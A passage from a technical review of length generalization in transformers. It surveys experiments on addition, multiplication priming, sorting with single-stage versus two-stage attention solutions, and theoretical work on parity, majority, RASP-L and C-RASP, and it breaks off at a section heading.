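Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten networks on the same examples in the same order, varying only the initial weights. All ten reached nearly zero training loss and added numbers perfectly at the lengths used in training, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. McLeish and colleagues describe the results in that work as ranging from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits.

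Another experiment combined three sets of starting values with five data orders. The order alone could change the result, though some starting values did well with every order. Accuracy on longer sums also fluctuated during training. Increasing the network from 25 million to 268 million parameters did not noticeably reduce the differences between runs, and weight decay reduced them only a little. Strong dropout made performance on longer sums much worse.

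The training data therefore did not determine which solution the networks learned, a case of underspecification in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues. If each run had a one-in-five chance of success, the best of ten would still succeed 89% of the time. A best-of-ten success thus shows that the design and the data permit a solution that extends to longer sums, but it is weak evidence of how often training finds one. The encodings built around columns seem more dependable, judging by the averages of McLeish and colleagues and the medians of Cho and colleagues, although with only three or eight runs, luck could have affected the results.

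Leaving aside two runs with almost no correct answers, Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that over 90% of the FIRE networks' wrong answers on 100-digit sums contained a single wrong digit, and that the mistakes followed no systematic pattern. These networks seem to have followed a largely correct procedure with occasional slips. Networks with other encodings instead failed to locate the start or end of the sum and stopped too early.

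### Adding longer examples to the training data

A different remedy is to add a few longer examples to the training data, which Jelassi and colleagues call priming. They tried it on multiplication, where relative encodings had not been enough. A network trained to multiply numbers of up to five digits by three-digit numbers scored 0% when the longer number had six digits. When they included 50 products with a 35-digit number among the 5,000 training examples, the network reached nearly 100% on new products of that length and stayed accurate on short ones. Fewer than 25 such examples had no effect.

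Fine-tuning on the long products after training took about 1,000 examples, and the network lost its ability to multiply short numbers.

Priming worked only at the lengths it included. After priming with 35-digit numbers alone, the network failed at lengths between those in its original training data and 35, and after priming with even lengths, it failed on odd ones. A network that multiplies numbers of 34 and 36 digits but not 35 has not learned the schoolbook procedure. With 500 examples spread over all lengths from 6 to 35, accuracy exceeded 95% at every length. Because the network had now seen every tested length in training, this test measured how few long examples are enough, not whether the network can apply the rule to new lengths without them.

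The longer examples can also come from a related task. According to *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026), Cai and colleagues (2025) trained networks on short versions of a main task together with longer versions of a similar one, which helped the networks handle longer inputs on the main task. For addition, the related task could give the network practice in matching distant digits.

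Nevermann and Gros found that the benefit is unreliable. They used two copying tasks, in which a network must reproduce ten symbols after a delay, or only the even numbers among them. One of the position encodings they tested was rotary encoding, which is standard in large language models and rotates vectors by an angle that depends on position. With it, training on both tasks mostly reduced accuracy at new delays. With two other encodings, training on both tasks improved accuracy at delays slightly longer than those in training but reduced it at much longer ones. When the two tasks had widely separated delays, accuracy with these two encodings fell even at delays in the training data.

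A network can also produce its own longer training examples. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a standard transformer answers problems slightly harder than those it has learned, then trains on the answers that pass a filter. Repeating this extends the range of arithmetic, maze and string problems it can solve, sometimes exponentially.

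The filter checks the length of each answer and takes a majority vote. Length is a useful check for addition because the sum of two n-digit numbers always has n or n + 1 digits. Voting reduces random errors. If three independent answers are each right 90% of the time, at least two of them are right 97% of the time. Voting helps little when the answers come from a shared shortcut, because the shortcut produces the same wrong answer each time.

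Errors that get through the filter can accumulate, because wrong answers in the training data lead to more wrong answers at the next length. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* calls this an error avalanche and reports that even weak checks help prevent it.

### Repeating the same layers

Long addition repeats the same step for every column, so looped transformers seem well suited to it. McLeish and colleagues found some support for this in tests with FIRE position encodings or none, where looped transformers did better on longer sums than ordinary ones with about ten times as many parameters.

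In 2026, Kuo and colleagues trained looped networks without a position encoding on binary addition and varied how many rounds the network ran for each training sum. One version always used 20 rounds, another used as many rounds as the numbers had digits, and a third added or subtracted up to five rounds at random. In a fourth, the network learned a probability for stopping after each round, and training rewarded stopping where the loss was low. The table gives the average accuracy on sums of 20 to 60 digits after training on sums of fewer than 20 digits.

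| Rounds in training | Best round, chosen with the answer | Round fixed by a rule | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points |
| Number of digits | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| Number of digits, varied by up to 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| Learned stopping | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores in the first percentage column. Random and learned stopping reduced the variation between runs and brought the usable score closer to the best possible score, but average accuracy with learned stopping stayed at or above 90% only up to 30 digits.

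Kuo and colleagues attribute the instability to a spurious correlation between the length of the input and the number of rounds. This correlation links length to the amount of computation, not to any digit of the sum, so it is not a misleading clue to the answer. It also cannot be the whole explanation, because results varied considerably between seeds even in the version that always used 20 rounds, where the correlation was absent.

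A second possible reason, which Kuo and colleagues also discuss, is that training at a single number of rounds lets the network depend on stopping at exactly that point. This is supported by the fact that training on several neighbouring numbers of rounds at once also reduced the spread. But consistent results can still be poor. On a copying task, learned stopping made the runs agree more closely, but its best-round accuracy was 43.2%, compared with 68.7% when the number of rounds was matched to the length.

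These networks did much worse than the looped ones with Abacus embeddings. The two studies also differ in number base, digit order and position encoding, so the gap does not show which of these matters most.

### Untrained positions and unfamiliar distances

Most of the failures in this section have causes other than a spurious clue. The clearest example is networks with absolute encodings, which never saw a digit in the later places during training. The results on addition without carries and on sums modulo 100 both point to this cause. However, networks don't learn each place entirely separately. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, a network trained without the digit 5 in the units column still correctly answered 66% of sums with a 5 there, so it had transferred some of what it learned in the other columns.

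Training every position is not enough either. Cho and colleagues gave networks with absolute encodings a random starting position, so that training covered all the position vectors. These networks still did poorly on longer numbers. Their training had not included matching digits that are far apart.

Nevermann and Gros designed their copying tasks to separate these two causes. They kept every input at 256 tokens, so no position was new, and changed only the delay between a symbol and its copy. After training on delays of 15 to 25 tokens, networks without a position encoding handled other delays best, followed by those with ALiBi, which lowers the attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens, and then those with a rotary encoding. A wider range of training delays helped, but the gain was smaller than the increase in range.

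Without a position encoding, these transformers can still infer order indirectly, because each position receives information only from earlier ones. The result for networks without an encoding does not carry over directly to addition. In experiments by Zhou, Alon and colleagues, networks with FIRE generalized to much longer additions than those without an encoding.

A network that matches digits correctly only at distances that appeared in its training data has learned a shortcut in the broad sense. But the data contain no misleading feature, so balancing the examples would not help.

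### Does the format supply the rule?

Index hints, Abacus embeddings and position coupling all mark for the network which digits belong together. If finding those digits is the hardest part of long addition, the designers have solved it in advance, and a score of 95% on 200-digit sums does not show that a network can learn the rule from examples alone. Cho and colleagues describe position coupling as a way to put the known structure of a task into the network, and they leave tasks with hidden structure to future work.

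McLeish and colleagues point out that people also begin long addition by aligning the digits in columns. Few would say that a pupil who uses squared paper to align them cannot add. Even with the columns aligned, the network still has to learn from examples how to add digits and pass on carries, and then do both in columns far beyond the training lengths. This is a good reply if the question is whether a transformer can learn a repeatable procedure.

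It is less convincing as evidence that a network can learn the whole rule. A pupil who knows how to add can line up 457 and 46 without help, whereas these networks receive the alignment from a program written for this one task. Even the earlier success of Jelassi and colleagues with relative encodings had some help of this kind. They padded short numbers to the length of the longest test numbers, so for two numbers of equal length the matching digits were as far apart in training as in the tests.

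Abacus embeddings mark a digit's place within its number but not a number's place in a list, and in sorting tests they helped only with longer numbers. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. On numbers of up to 30 digits, networks with Abacus embeddings reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 55.3% for FIRE. On lists of up to 30 numbers, they reached only 9.7%, compared with 21.4% for FIRE.

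In a general language model, digit alignment would also have to work alongside ordinary text. McLeish and colleagues found that Abacus embeddings improved addition when combined with FIRE or a rotary encoding, but they did not test these combinations on natural language.

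## Sorting: two solutions that fit the training data equally well

Networks trained on addition often failed on longer numbers because some positions or distances had never occurred in training. Sorting a list of whole numbers avoids both problems because a network can do it without knowing each number's position in the list, yet some networks still fail on longer lists. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort lists of one fixed length and found two kinds of solution. Both sorted lists of that length perfectly, but only one kept working on longer lists.

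Each list contained K different numbers drawn at random from 1 to N, typically with K = 16 and N = 256. Each number was a single token. The list was followed by a separator, and then the network wrote the numbers from smallest to largest. For 42, 7 and 19, the output is 7, 19, 42. At each step, the network has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written.

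The networks had two layers with one attention head each and no position encoding, so longer lists introduced no untrained positions. Training ran for 60,000 steps with 4,096 new lists per step, or about 246 million lists in total. Gatmiry and colleagues kept the data order fixed and varied only the starting weights, so any difference between the trained networks must come from those weights.

### Removing the second attention layer

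A single attention layer is enough for sorting, so the second is unnecessary. To find out whether trained networks used it anyway, Gatmiry and colleagues removed only that layer from each network and tested it again on lists of the training length. In almost every network, the share of lists sorted correctly either stayed at 100% or fell to about 0%. Removing the first attention layer instead reduced the share to 0% in every network.

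Gatmiry and colleagues call a network two-stage if it needs the second attention layer and single-stage if it does not. Two-stage networks sorted longer lists almost perfectly, up to the longest possible list, which contains every number in the range. Single-stage networks got worse as the lists grew. Both kinds had near-zero loss on lists of 16 numbers, so this is another case of underspecification, like the variation between seeds on addition. Here, though, the researchers could trace the variation to a difference inside the networks.

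### How each solution finds the next number

In a single-stage network, most of the attention goes to the next larger number, but some goes to numbers slightly above it. On lists of the training length, an average of 3.6 tokens each receive more than 4% of the attention. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the network's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then choose the right number from these candidates. The network often gives the right answer even when a wrong candidate receives the most attention.

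In a two-stage network, the first attention layer mostly handles small gaps between the current number and the next one, and the second handles large gaps. When the next number was 1 higher, most two-stage networks still found it without the second attention layer.

Gatmiry and colleagues also tested 23 two-stage networks, trained on lists of 32 numbers from 1 to 512, by forcing a layer's attention onto a wrong number and checking whether the network wrote that number. With gaps of 20 or more, redirecting the second layer almost always changed the answer. Redirecting the first layer, without letting the change reach the second, had almost no effect at those gaps but often changed the answer at a gap of 1.

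At medium gaps, the layers seem to work together. Suppose the network has just written 50, and the list also contains 53, 61 and 90. If the first layer attends to 61, it can pass on the information that the next number is no higher than 61. The second layer then only has to search between 50 and 61, where it finds 53. It needs a reliable ranking only of the few numbers in this window, not of the whole range from 1 to 256.

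An experiment by Gatmiry and colleagues supports this account. With 250 as the current number, they forced the first layer to attend to various higher numbers. The second layer then usually attended most to a number between 250 and the forced one. That number rose with the forced number but levelled off at about 300. At typical gaps, the second layer attended most to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

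### Why longer lists are more crowded

If more numbers come from the same range, they must lie closer together. Take the range from 1 to 19. Three numbers drawn from it, together with the end points 0 and 20, divide a distance of 20 into four stretches. All four stretches have the same average length, so the average gap is 20/4 = 5. With nine numbers it is 20/10 = 2, and with all 19 it is 1. In general, the average gap is

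(N + 1) / (K + 1).

The calculation gives the following values for lists drawn from 1 to 256. The last column counts every set of four consecutive integers, such as 81, 82, 83 and 84, wherever they appear in the unsorted list.

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Neighbours that differ by 1 | Average number of stretches of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.003 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% | 0.05 |
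| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 0.9 |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 15 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 253 |

Single close pairs are common in training. About 63% of random lists of 16 contain at least one pair of consecutive integers, and single-stage networks sort these lists correctly. Groups of several close numbers are rare in training. Four consecutive integers occur about once in 380 lists of 16, but about 15 times in a single list of 128.

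The single-stage solution handles crowding poorly because it spreads its attention over nearby numbers. In lists of 128, an average of 8.7 tokens each received more than 4% of its attention layer's attention, compared with only 3.1 in the first layer of two-stage networks. The more candidates there are, the harder it is to pick the right one from the mixture. This weakness adds almost nothing to the loss on lists of 16, so gradient descent does little to correct it, but it determines the result on longer lists.

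The two-column addition network described earlier also had a fault that rarely mattered in training, but its risk of error per column was the same at every length. In sorting, the risk of error at each step rises with length, so accuracy can fall much faster.

Yan, Swersky and colleagues had already found both parts of this explanation separately in *Neural Execution Engines* (2020). They trained a transformer to sort up to eight numbers between 0 and 255. It had trouble telling apart close numbers such as 53 and 54. On longer lists, its attention also became blurred, and it often wrote the same number repeatedly. On lists of 100, its accuracy was below 10%. Gatmiry and colleagues connect the two observations by pointing out that close numbers become common as lists grow.

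Yan and colleagues solved the problem by hiding the numbers that the network had already written. With this and other changes, a network sorted lists of 100 numbers without error after training on lists of up to eight. However, they also trained it on the intermediate steps of a standard sorting procedure, so it did not have to discover the procedure from finished answers.

### Short lists that defeat the single-stage solution

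If crowding causes the failure, a single-stage network should fail on a crowded list even at the training length. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this with lists of consecutive integers in random order. Single-stage networks could not sort them reliably, while two-stage networks could. Because these lists were no longer than the training lists, length cannot have caused the errors.

Only about one in 4 × 10²² lists of 16 numbers from 1 to 256 consists entirely of consecutive integers, so random testing would have had almost no chance of finding one. The network's 246 million training lists almost certainly contained none, yet two-stage networks sorted such lists.

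The weakness depends on the length of the training lists. On 32 consecutive integers, single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 chose the next number correctly 89% of the time. At that rate, the networks would sort only about 3% of such lists without a mistake if errors were independent. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 64 made no errors on 64 consecutive integers, because their training lists already contained closely spaced numbers.

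Training on longer lists creates the opposite weakness, because large gaps become rare. Gatmiry and colleagues tested lists with one wide gap and found that every network could handle gaps up to a certain size but failed abruptly beyond it. This limit shrank as the training lists grew longer, and it was usually higher for two-stage networks than for single-stage ones trained on lists of the same length.

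Two-stage networks also need enough close numbers in training to sort longer lists reliably. When the training lists had 16 or more numbers, every two-stage network sorted lists of 256 almost perfectly. With shorter training lists, results varied and no network was perfect. Among two-stage networks trained on lists of four, those whose first layer attended more to the input list at a gap of 1 did better on lists of 256 (correlation 0.77).

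One remedy could be to include crowded lists in the short training data. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with a network that read and wrote numbers digit by digit, training it on lists of four numbers that often shared leading digits. The network's error rate on such data was 1.7%, but on lists such as 1000, 6589, 6682 and 9999, it mixed up the digits of the two middle numbers in 6.6% of cases, for example by writing 6582 and 6689. Networks that treat each number as one token cannot make this particular error, but this result suggests that including close numbers in training may not be enough.

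### Finding the minimum and making change

Gatmiry and colleagues repeated the experiment with two related tasks. In one, the network had to find the smallest of 16 numbers drawn from 1 to 4,096, with repeats allowed. Here the pattern reversed, and single-stage networks did better than two-stage ones on longer lists.

The two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum. The two smallest numbers in a random list of 16 are about 240 apart on average, compared with about 4 in a list of 1,000. Inputs on which the two-stage solution fails therefore become common as lists grow.

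Single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. Attention gives a token with score a a weight proportional to eᵃ. If the minimum has score a₁ and n copies of the second-smallest number have score a₂ each, the minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if

a₁ − a₂ > ln n.

The difference has to be at least 2.3 for ten copies and 4.6 for a hundred. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the extra layer helps two-stage networks make this distinction. But many copies of one number are rare even in long lists, since a given number appears only 0.24 times on average in a random list of 1,000. The two-stage solution therefore does better on lists with many copies, which remain rare, but worse on inputs that become common as lists get longer.

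The other task was to make change greedily, by always subtracting the largest coin that fits. With coins of 25, 10, 4 and 1 and an amount of 39, the network has to write the remainders 14, 4 and 0. The training problems had eight coin values, and the test problems had more. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better. However, the networks did not fall into two clear groups, and the link between solution type and accuracy was weaker than in sorting.

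### Is the simpler solution more general?

When both layers started with weights of the same size, 74% of the networks in one sorting experiment learned the single-stage solution, the one that failed on longer lists. This is compatible with the common argument that training favours simple solutions, but it contradicts the accompanying claim that simple solutions work better on new data. In minimum-finding, the single-stage solution was the more general one, so the number of attention layers a solution uses does not show how well it will extend to longer inputs.

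Some other measures of simplicity might favour the two-stage solution, which divides the search into two easier searches. Its second layer also ranks numbers more smoothly within its window than the first layer does across the whole range. Someone who believes that simpler solutions generalize better could therefore argue that counting layers is the wrong measure. They would have to choose a measure before seeing which solution extends to longer inputs, because otherwise their claim could not be tested.

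The failure also depends on the main experiment's limit of one attention head per layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, the networks worked on longer lists whether or not they used the second layer. Networks with only one layer also succeeded with two heads but failed with one. So sorting long lists does not require a second layer, and the one-head failure does not show that larger transformers, which have many heads per layer, share this weakness.

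Adding layers did not remove the problem when each layer had only one head. Four-layer networks that needed only the first attention layer failed on longer lists, while those that used two or more succeeded.

Which inputs a solution gets wrong, and whether they become more common with length, is a better guide than simplicity. Researchers can often work out part of this before training by calculating how inputs change as they get longer. They can then build short inputs with the properties of long ones. For sorting, these are the lists of consecutive integers.

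### The size of the starting weights

Gatmiry and colleagues could choose the solution almost at will by changing the size of the starting weights. Their standard setting drew the weights of both layers at random with a standard deviation of 0.01. They then trained 100 networks on lists of 16 numbers from 1 to 128 for each of several settings:

| First layer | Second layer | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
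| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |

A possible reason is that a layer with larger starting weights gets larger gradients and so learns first. If that is the first layer, it may solve the task before the second becomes useful. In single-stage networks, the second attention layer almost never attends to the number the network is about to write, which fits this explanation.

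Most of the steered networks generalised as expected for their solution type. The exceptions were some networks whose second layer started with much larger weights. They relied too heavily on that layer, divided the work less clearly by gap size and did worse on longer lists. They still counted as two-stage in the removal test, so that result does not guarantee good performance on longer lists.

Changing the size of the weights in both layers together had a less regular effect. With very small weights, about half the networks became two-stage, and with very large ones, almost none did. Between these extremes, which solution was more common varied with the size of the weights.

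The difficulty of the task and the capacity of the network also affected which solution a network learned. Almost all networks were single-stage when the numbers came from 1 to 64, while most were two-stage with a range from 1 to 512. With a range of 256, the share of two-stage networks fell from 100% to 0% as the length of the networks' vectors rose from 32 to 80. Wider networks were therefore more likely to learn the single-stage solution, which is the one that fails. Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that training uses the second layer when the task is hard relative to the network's capacity.

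Researchers can steer training toward a solution only if they already know which one they want. Starting the second layer with larger weights helps in sorting, but encouraging a two-stage solution would be wrong for finding the minimum.

### Training time, weight decay and dropout

Gatmiry and colleagues compared 775 networks after 60,000 and 100,000 training steps, and none had switched between the single-stage and two-stage solutions. Sixteen had stopped solving the task, and 14 of these belonged to the group with the shortest vectors. The comparison does not show whether accuracy on longer lists changed within each solution type.

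In other tasks, longer training can worsen performance on longer inputs. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes networks trained on three-digit sums and tested on six-digit ones. After 500 passes through the data, some attention patterns needed for the additional digits seemed to break down, which may have lowered accuracy on those digits.

The most detailed evidence on training time and regularisation comes from Vasylenko and colleagues, who studied language models on long texts rather than sorting. Longer training and weight decay made their models worse on longer texts. Dropout helped, though how much depended on where in the network it was applied.

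When dropout sets a share p of the values to zero, it multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average unchanged. In the usual arrangement, a normalisation step follows and divides all values by their typical size. Dropout increases this typical size, so the normalised values are smaller in training than in use. Vasylenko and colleagues calculate that the average input to the next layer shrinks by a factor of about

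1 / √(1 + κp/(1 − p)),

where κ is the mean square of the values exposed to dropout divided by the mean square of the whole input to the normalisation step. For p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the average is about 9% smaller in training. Applying dropout after normalisation removes this difference.

On the planted-item test mentioned earlier, the model with p = 0.3 and the usual arrangement scored 82% on texts twice as long as those in training and 6% on texts four times as long. With dropout after normalisation, it scored 100% at both lengths, but its score on a broader set of tasks at the training length fell from 83.5 to 74.1.

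These results seem to conflict with the addition experiments by Zhou, Alon and colleagues, in which strong dropout made performance on longer sums much worse. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the difference to the usual placement of dropout. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on addition.

In their experiment closest to a rule-based task, they trained the recurrent model Mamba-2 to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens and tested it on sequences of 150. Over five seeds, exact match averaged 33% with weight decay, 43% without it and 62% with dropout after normalisation. Regularisation can therefore affect how well a network applies an exact rule to longer inputs, at least in this recurrent model.

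The sorting experiments varied the starting weights, the range of numbers, network size and training length, but not dropout or weight decay, so it is uncertain whether the same settings would help a network sort longer lists. Dropout might discourage a network from relying on one attention layer, or it might make the network worse at telling close numbers apart.

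## Parity, majority and lookup: which rules extend to longer inputs

Whether a network trained to sort handles longer lists depends largely on its starting weights. For some other rules, almost every transformer trained on short inputs fails on longer ones. Theorists study this difference with tasks on strings of 0s and 1s that are simple enough for proofs. In parity, a network has to determine whether the number of 1s is odd or even. In majority, it has to determine whether the 1s outnumber the 0s. In lookup, the string is followed by an index, and the network has to output the symbol at that position. The string 0110111 contains five 1s, so its parity is odd and the 1s are in the majority. Lookup with index 4 gives the fourth symbol, 0.

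Transformers usually extend majority to longer strings fairly well, lookup much less well and parity hardly at all, even though all three rules are easy to state for any length.

### Memory and the Chomsky hierarchy

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks such tasks by the memory a machine needs to solve them. Tasks at the lowest level need only a fixed number of internal states. Those at the next level need a stack, which is a pile of symbols of which only the top one is accessible. The third level requires a tape whose length is proportional to the input's, and the highest requires an unlimited tape. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) used this ranking to compare types of network.

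Parity is at the lowest level of the hierarchy because a machine with only two states, "odd" and "even", can compute it by switching states at every 1. Majority is higher because the machine has to store how far the 1s are ahead, which can grow without limit. Hahn and Rofin (2024) report in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that recurrent networks, which keep a running state, easily learn parity and extend it to longer strings. They also cite several studies, including the one by Delétang and colleagues, in which transformers had trouble with parity. A transformer processes all symbols at once in a fixed number of layers, so it has no running state to switch. Transformers do well on majority, so the hierarchy puts these two tasks in the wrong order for them.

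### How much a single symbol matters

Hahn and Rofin trace the difficulty of parity to its sensitivity. The sensitivity s(x, f) of a yes-or-no function f at a string x is the number of symbols that would each change the answer if they alone were different. The average over all strings of length n is

asₙ(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ s(x, f).

In parity, changing any symbol changes the answer, so the average sensitivity for an input of n symbols is n. When the task is to name the first symbol, the average sensitivity is 1, because only that symbol affects the answer. In majority, changing a single symbol matters only when the vote is nearly tied. Among the eight strings of three symbols, 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0 and the other six have sensitivity 2, so the average is 1.5. For longer strings, the average grows in proportion to √n and is about 8 at 101 symbols.

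An attention head that spreads its weight over the whole string gives each symbol a weight of about 1/n. Changing one symbol therefore shifts the result only slightly, but a parity network has to turn this shift into the opposite answer. It can do so with large parameters or with layer normalisation, a step that divides a vector by the spread of its values and so magnifies small differences when the spread is small. Hahn and Rofin prove that

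C · E[M²] ≥ asₙ(f) / √(n log n) − H/n,

where C depends on the size of the parameters, M measures the magnification and H is the number of attention heads. For majority and the first symbol, the right-hand side stays bounded as n grows. For parity it grows almost as fast as √n, so longer strings require ever larger parameters or ever stronger magnification.

Such a solution is fragile. On long enough strings, even a tiny random change to a parity network's parameters changes its outputs, which should be +1 or −1, by a mean square of nearly 1 or more. Replacing every correct output with 0 would change them by a mean square of exactly 1. The solution therefore sits in a very narrow dip in the loss, which gradient descent is unlikely to find. When Hahn and Rofin trained networks on longer and longer strings, the loss became steeper around the solutions for parity but not around those for majority.

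This explains a gap between what transformers can represent and what they learn. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak built by hand a transformer that computes parity, but ordinary training did not produce one. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that the fragility is much smaller if the network writes intermediate steps.

Sensitivity cannot explain why networks have trouble with lookup. For any given index, only one symbol of the string affects the answer, so the average sensitivity to the string is 1, the same as for naming the first symbol.

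### Short programs for transformers

In the paper with the counting experiment described earlier, Zhou and colleagues proposed a different criterion, the length of the program a task needs in RASP-L, a language made for transformers. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, which Weiss and colleagues published in 2021. Each instruction either applies the same operation to every position separately, as a feed-forward layer does, or lets each position gather information from earlier positions that meet a condition, as attention does. RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it limits what a program can do with position numbers.

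Counting from one number to another has a short program for choosing the next token:

1. Find the most recent start symbol and read the two numbers after it as a and b.
2. Read the last token. If it is the marker that ends the prompt, write a. If it equals b, write the end symbol.
3. Otherwise, write the last number plus 1.

Suppose a is 2, b is 5 and the network has written 2, 3, 4. The last token is 4, so the program writes 5. The last token is now 5, which equals b, so the program writes the end symbol. No step depends on how many numbers lie between a and b. The program needs no loop of its own because the network runs again for every token.

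The RASP-L conjecture states that a transformer with nearly perfect accuracy on its training distribution is likely to extend to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can represent the rule at every length.
- The rule has a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are diverse enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails elsewhere.

The diversity condition excludes shortcuts, such as a program that always stops after ten numbers because every training example had ten. The conjecture rests on the idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set. This is a form of simplicity bias, but researchers can specify the measure of simplicity before they test a network.

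In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, networks did well on longer inputs only for tasks that the researchers could write short programs for. Networks also learned these tasks faster. For parity and addition, the researchers changed the input format and the intermediate steps until a short program existed, and networks then extended both tasks to longer inputs. On another task, finding the most common symbol, badly chosen intermediate steps made networks do worse on longer inputs.

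This record is good but not conclusive. The main comparison used test inputs only ten symbols longer than the training inputs. Failing to find a short program also does not prove that none exists, and nobody could prove this because RASP-L had no complete formal definition. Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict results and do not claim that trained networks contain these programs.

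### A counting program for majority, and none for parity

Yang and Chiang introduced C-RASP in 2024, and *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls it the standard formalism for studying what transformers can do. A C-RASP program consists of true-or-false statements about the string up to the current position. The count #[P] is the number of positions so far where statement P was true. Programs can add and subtract counts, multiply them by fixed numbers, compare the result with a constant, and combine statements with "and", "or" and "not".

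Majority takes one line:

#[1] − #[0] > 0

The string 0110111 has five 1s and two 0s, a difference of 3, so it is true that 1s are the majority. A transformer can make this check by attending equally to every position and testing whether the average is above 1/2.

Counts can also be nested. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program that checks whether brackets balance without ever being nested more than four deep. In slightly shortened form:

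- *within*: #[open] − #[close] ≥ 0 and #[open] − #[close] ≤ 4
- *always*: #[not *within*] = 0
- *answer*: *always* and #[open] − #[close] = 0

This program has depth two because *always* counts positions at which a statement about counts is false. The majority program has depth one.

No C-RASP program of any depth computes parity, which can be shown using strings of only 1s. In these strings, a statement about the current symbol has the same truth value at every position. Once a statement's truth value stops changing, the count of positions so far where it is true either stays constant or grows by 1 at each position. A weighted sum of such counts eventually rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant, so comparing it with a fixed number eventually always gives the same result. The same reasoning applies at each further level of nesting. Every C-RASP program therefore gives the same answer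 for all sufficiently long strings of 1s, but the correct answer alternates between odd and even with each added 1.

Some versions of C-RASP also have position signals that repeat after a fixed number of places. These would distinguish odd-length strings of 1s from even-length ones. The argument still works if enough 0s separate the 1s that every 1 falls on the same signal.

### A guarantee under idealised training

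*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) connects these programs to training. With absolute position encodings, longer inputs need more position vectors, so no single ordinary transformer covers all lengths. The paper therefore defines a limit transformer, a mathematical object that accepts inputs of any length. Its parameters have limited precision, and its attention scores include an extra term that depends on the two positions involved. The paper's guarantee of length generalization requires that the position vectors repeat after a fixed number of places, and that the extra term depend only on the distance between positions and be zero beyond a certain distance. Limit transformers that meet these conditions can compute any rule that has a C-RASP program.

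The idealised training procedure considers, for each n, all transformers that accept inputs of up to n symbols. It keeps those that are correct on every input of up to n/2 symbols, and from these it selects one whose complexity score is as low as possible or very close to it. The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the precision and the size of the parameters. It also includes a penalty for attention that depends on position,

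Σ |p₁ᵀKᵀQpⱼ|²,

where p₁ and pⱼ are the vectors for positions 1 and j, K and Q are the matrices that determine a head's attention scores, and the sum covers all layers, heads and positions. The penalty discourages accidental links between distant positions that never occur together in training.

Huang and colleagues prove that if a suitable limit transformer computes the rule, then for all large enough n, every network selected by training on inputs of up to n/2 symbols is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols. The converse also holds if the complexity scores stay bounded. The selected networks extend to longer inputs because a bounded score leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so sufficiently long training inputs rule out all the wrong ones.

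Unlike this procedure, real training uses a sample of the inputs instead of all of them, may not reach zero error, and does not minimise this particular score. Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting values tend to keep the position penalty low, so the score captures part of what ordinary training does. They also require the network's computation to be the same wherever the input begins in a longer text. Their experiments confirmed the theory's predictions of success and failure across a range of tasks, which suggests that the idealised procedure keeps the most important features of real training. But the theorem does not establish how large n has to be.

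### Computing a sufficient training length

Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from a bound c on the size of a rule's C-RASP program, once programs have depth two or more. A training length N is sufficient if any two programs of size at most c that behave differently disagree on some string of at most N symbols. A learner that has seen the answers to all strings up to that length can then rule out every wrong program within the size bound. The required length grows faster than any computable function of c.

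Yang and colleagues' proof uses the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers (Hilbert's tenth problem). They translate each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. How many times each symbol appears in that string encodes the solution. If N were computable, one could decide any equation by running its program on every string up to length N. If the program accepted none of them, it would accept no string at all, and the equation would have no solution. Since no algorithm can decide every equation, N is not computable.

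The theorem is about the worst program of each size, so it does not imply that every rule needs extremely long training strings. In 2025, Chen and colleagues had already found computable bounds for depth-one programs. For majority, it is enough to train on strings whose length is proportional to the square of the largest constant allowed in the program.

The training length sufficient for generalization also has a computable bound for programs that can add counts but not subtract them. Such a program can check for at least five 1s but cannot compare the number of 1s with the number of 0s. Yang and colleagues show that this restricted language, C-RASP₊, matches transformers that store every number with fixed precision, as real computers do. The sufficient length is exponential in the size of the program, and in the worst case the training data must include at least one string of exponential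 length.

### Compressed strings and bounded parity

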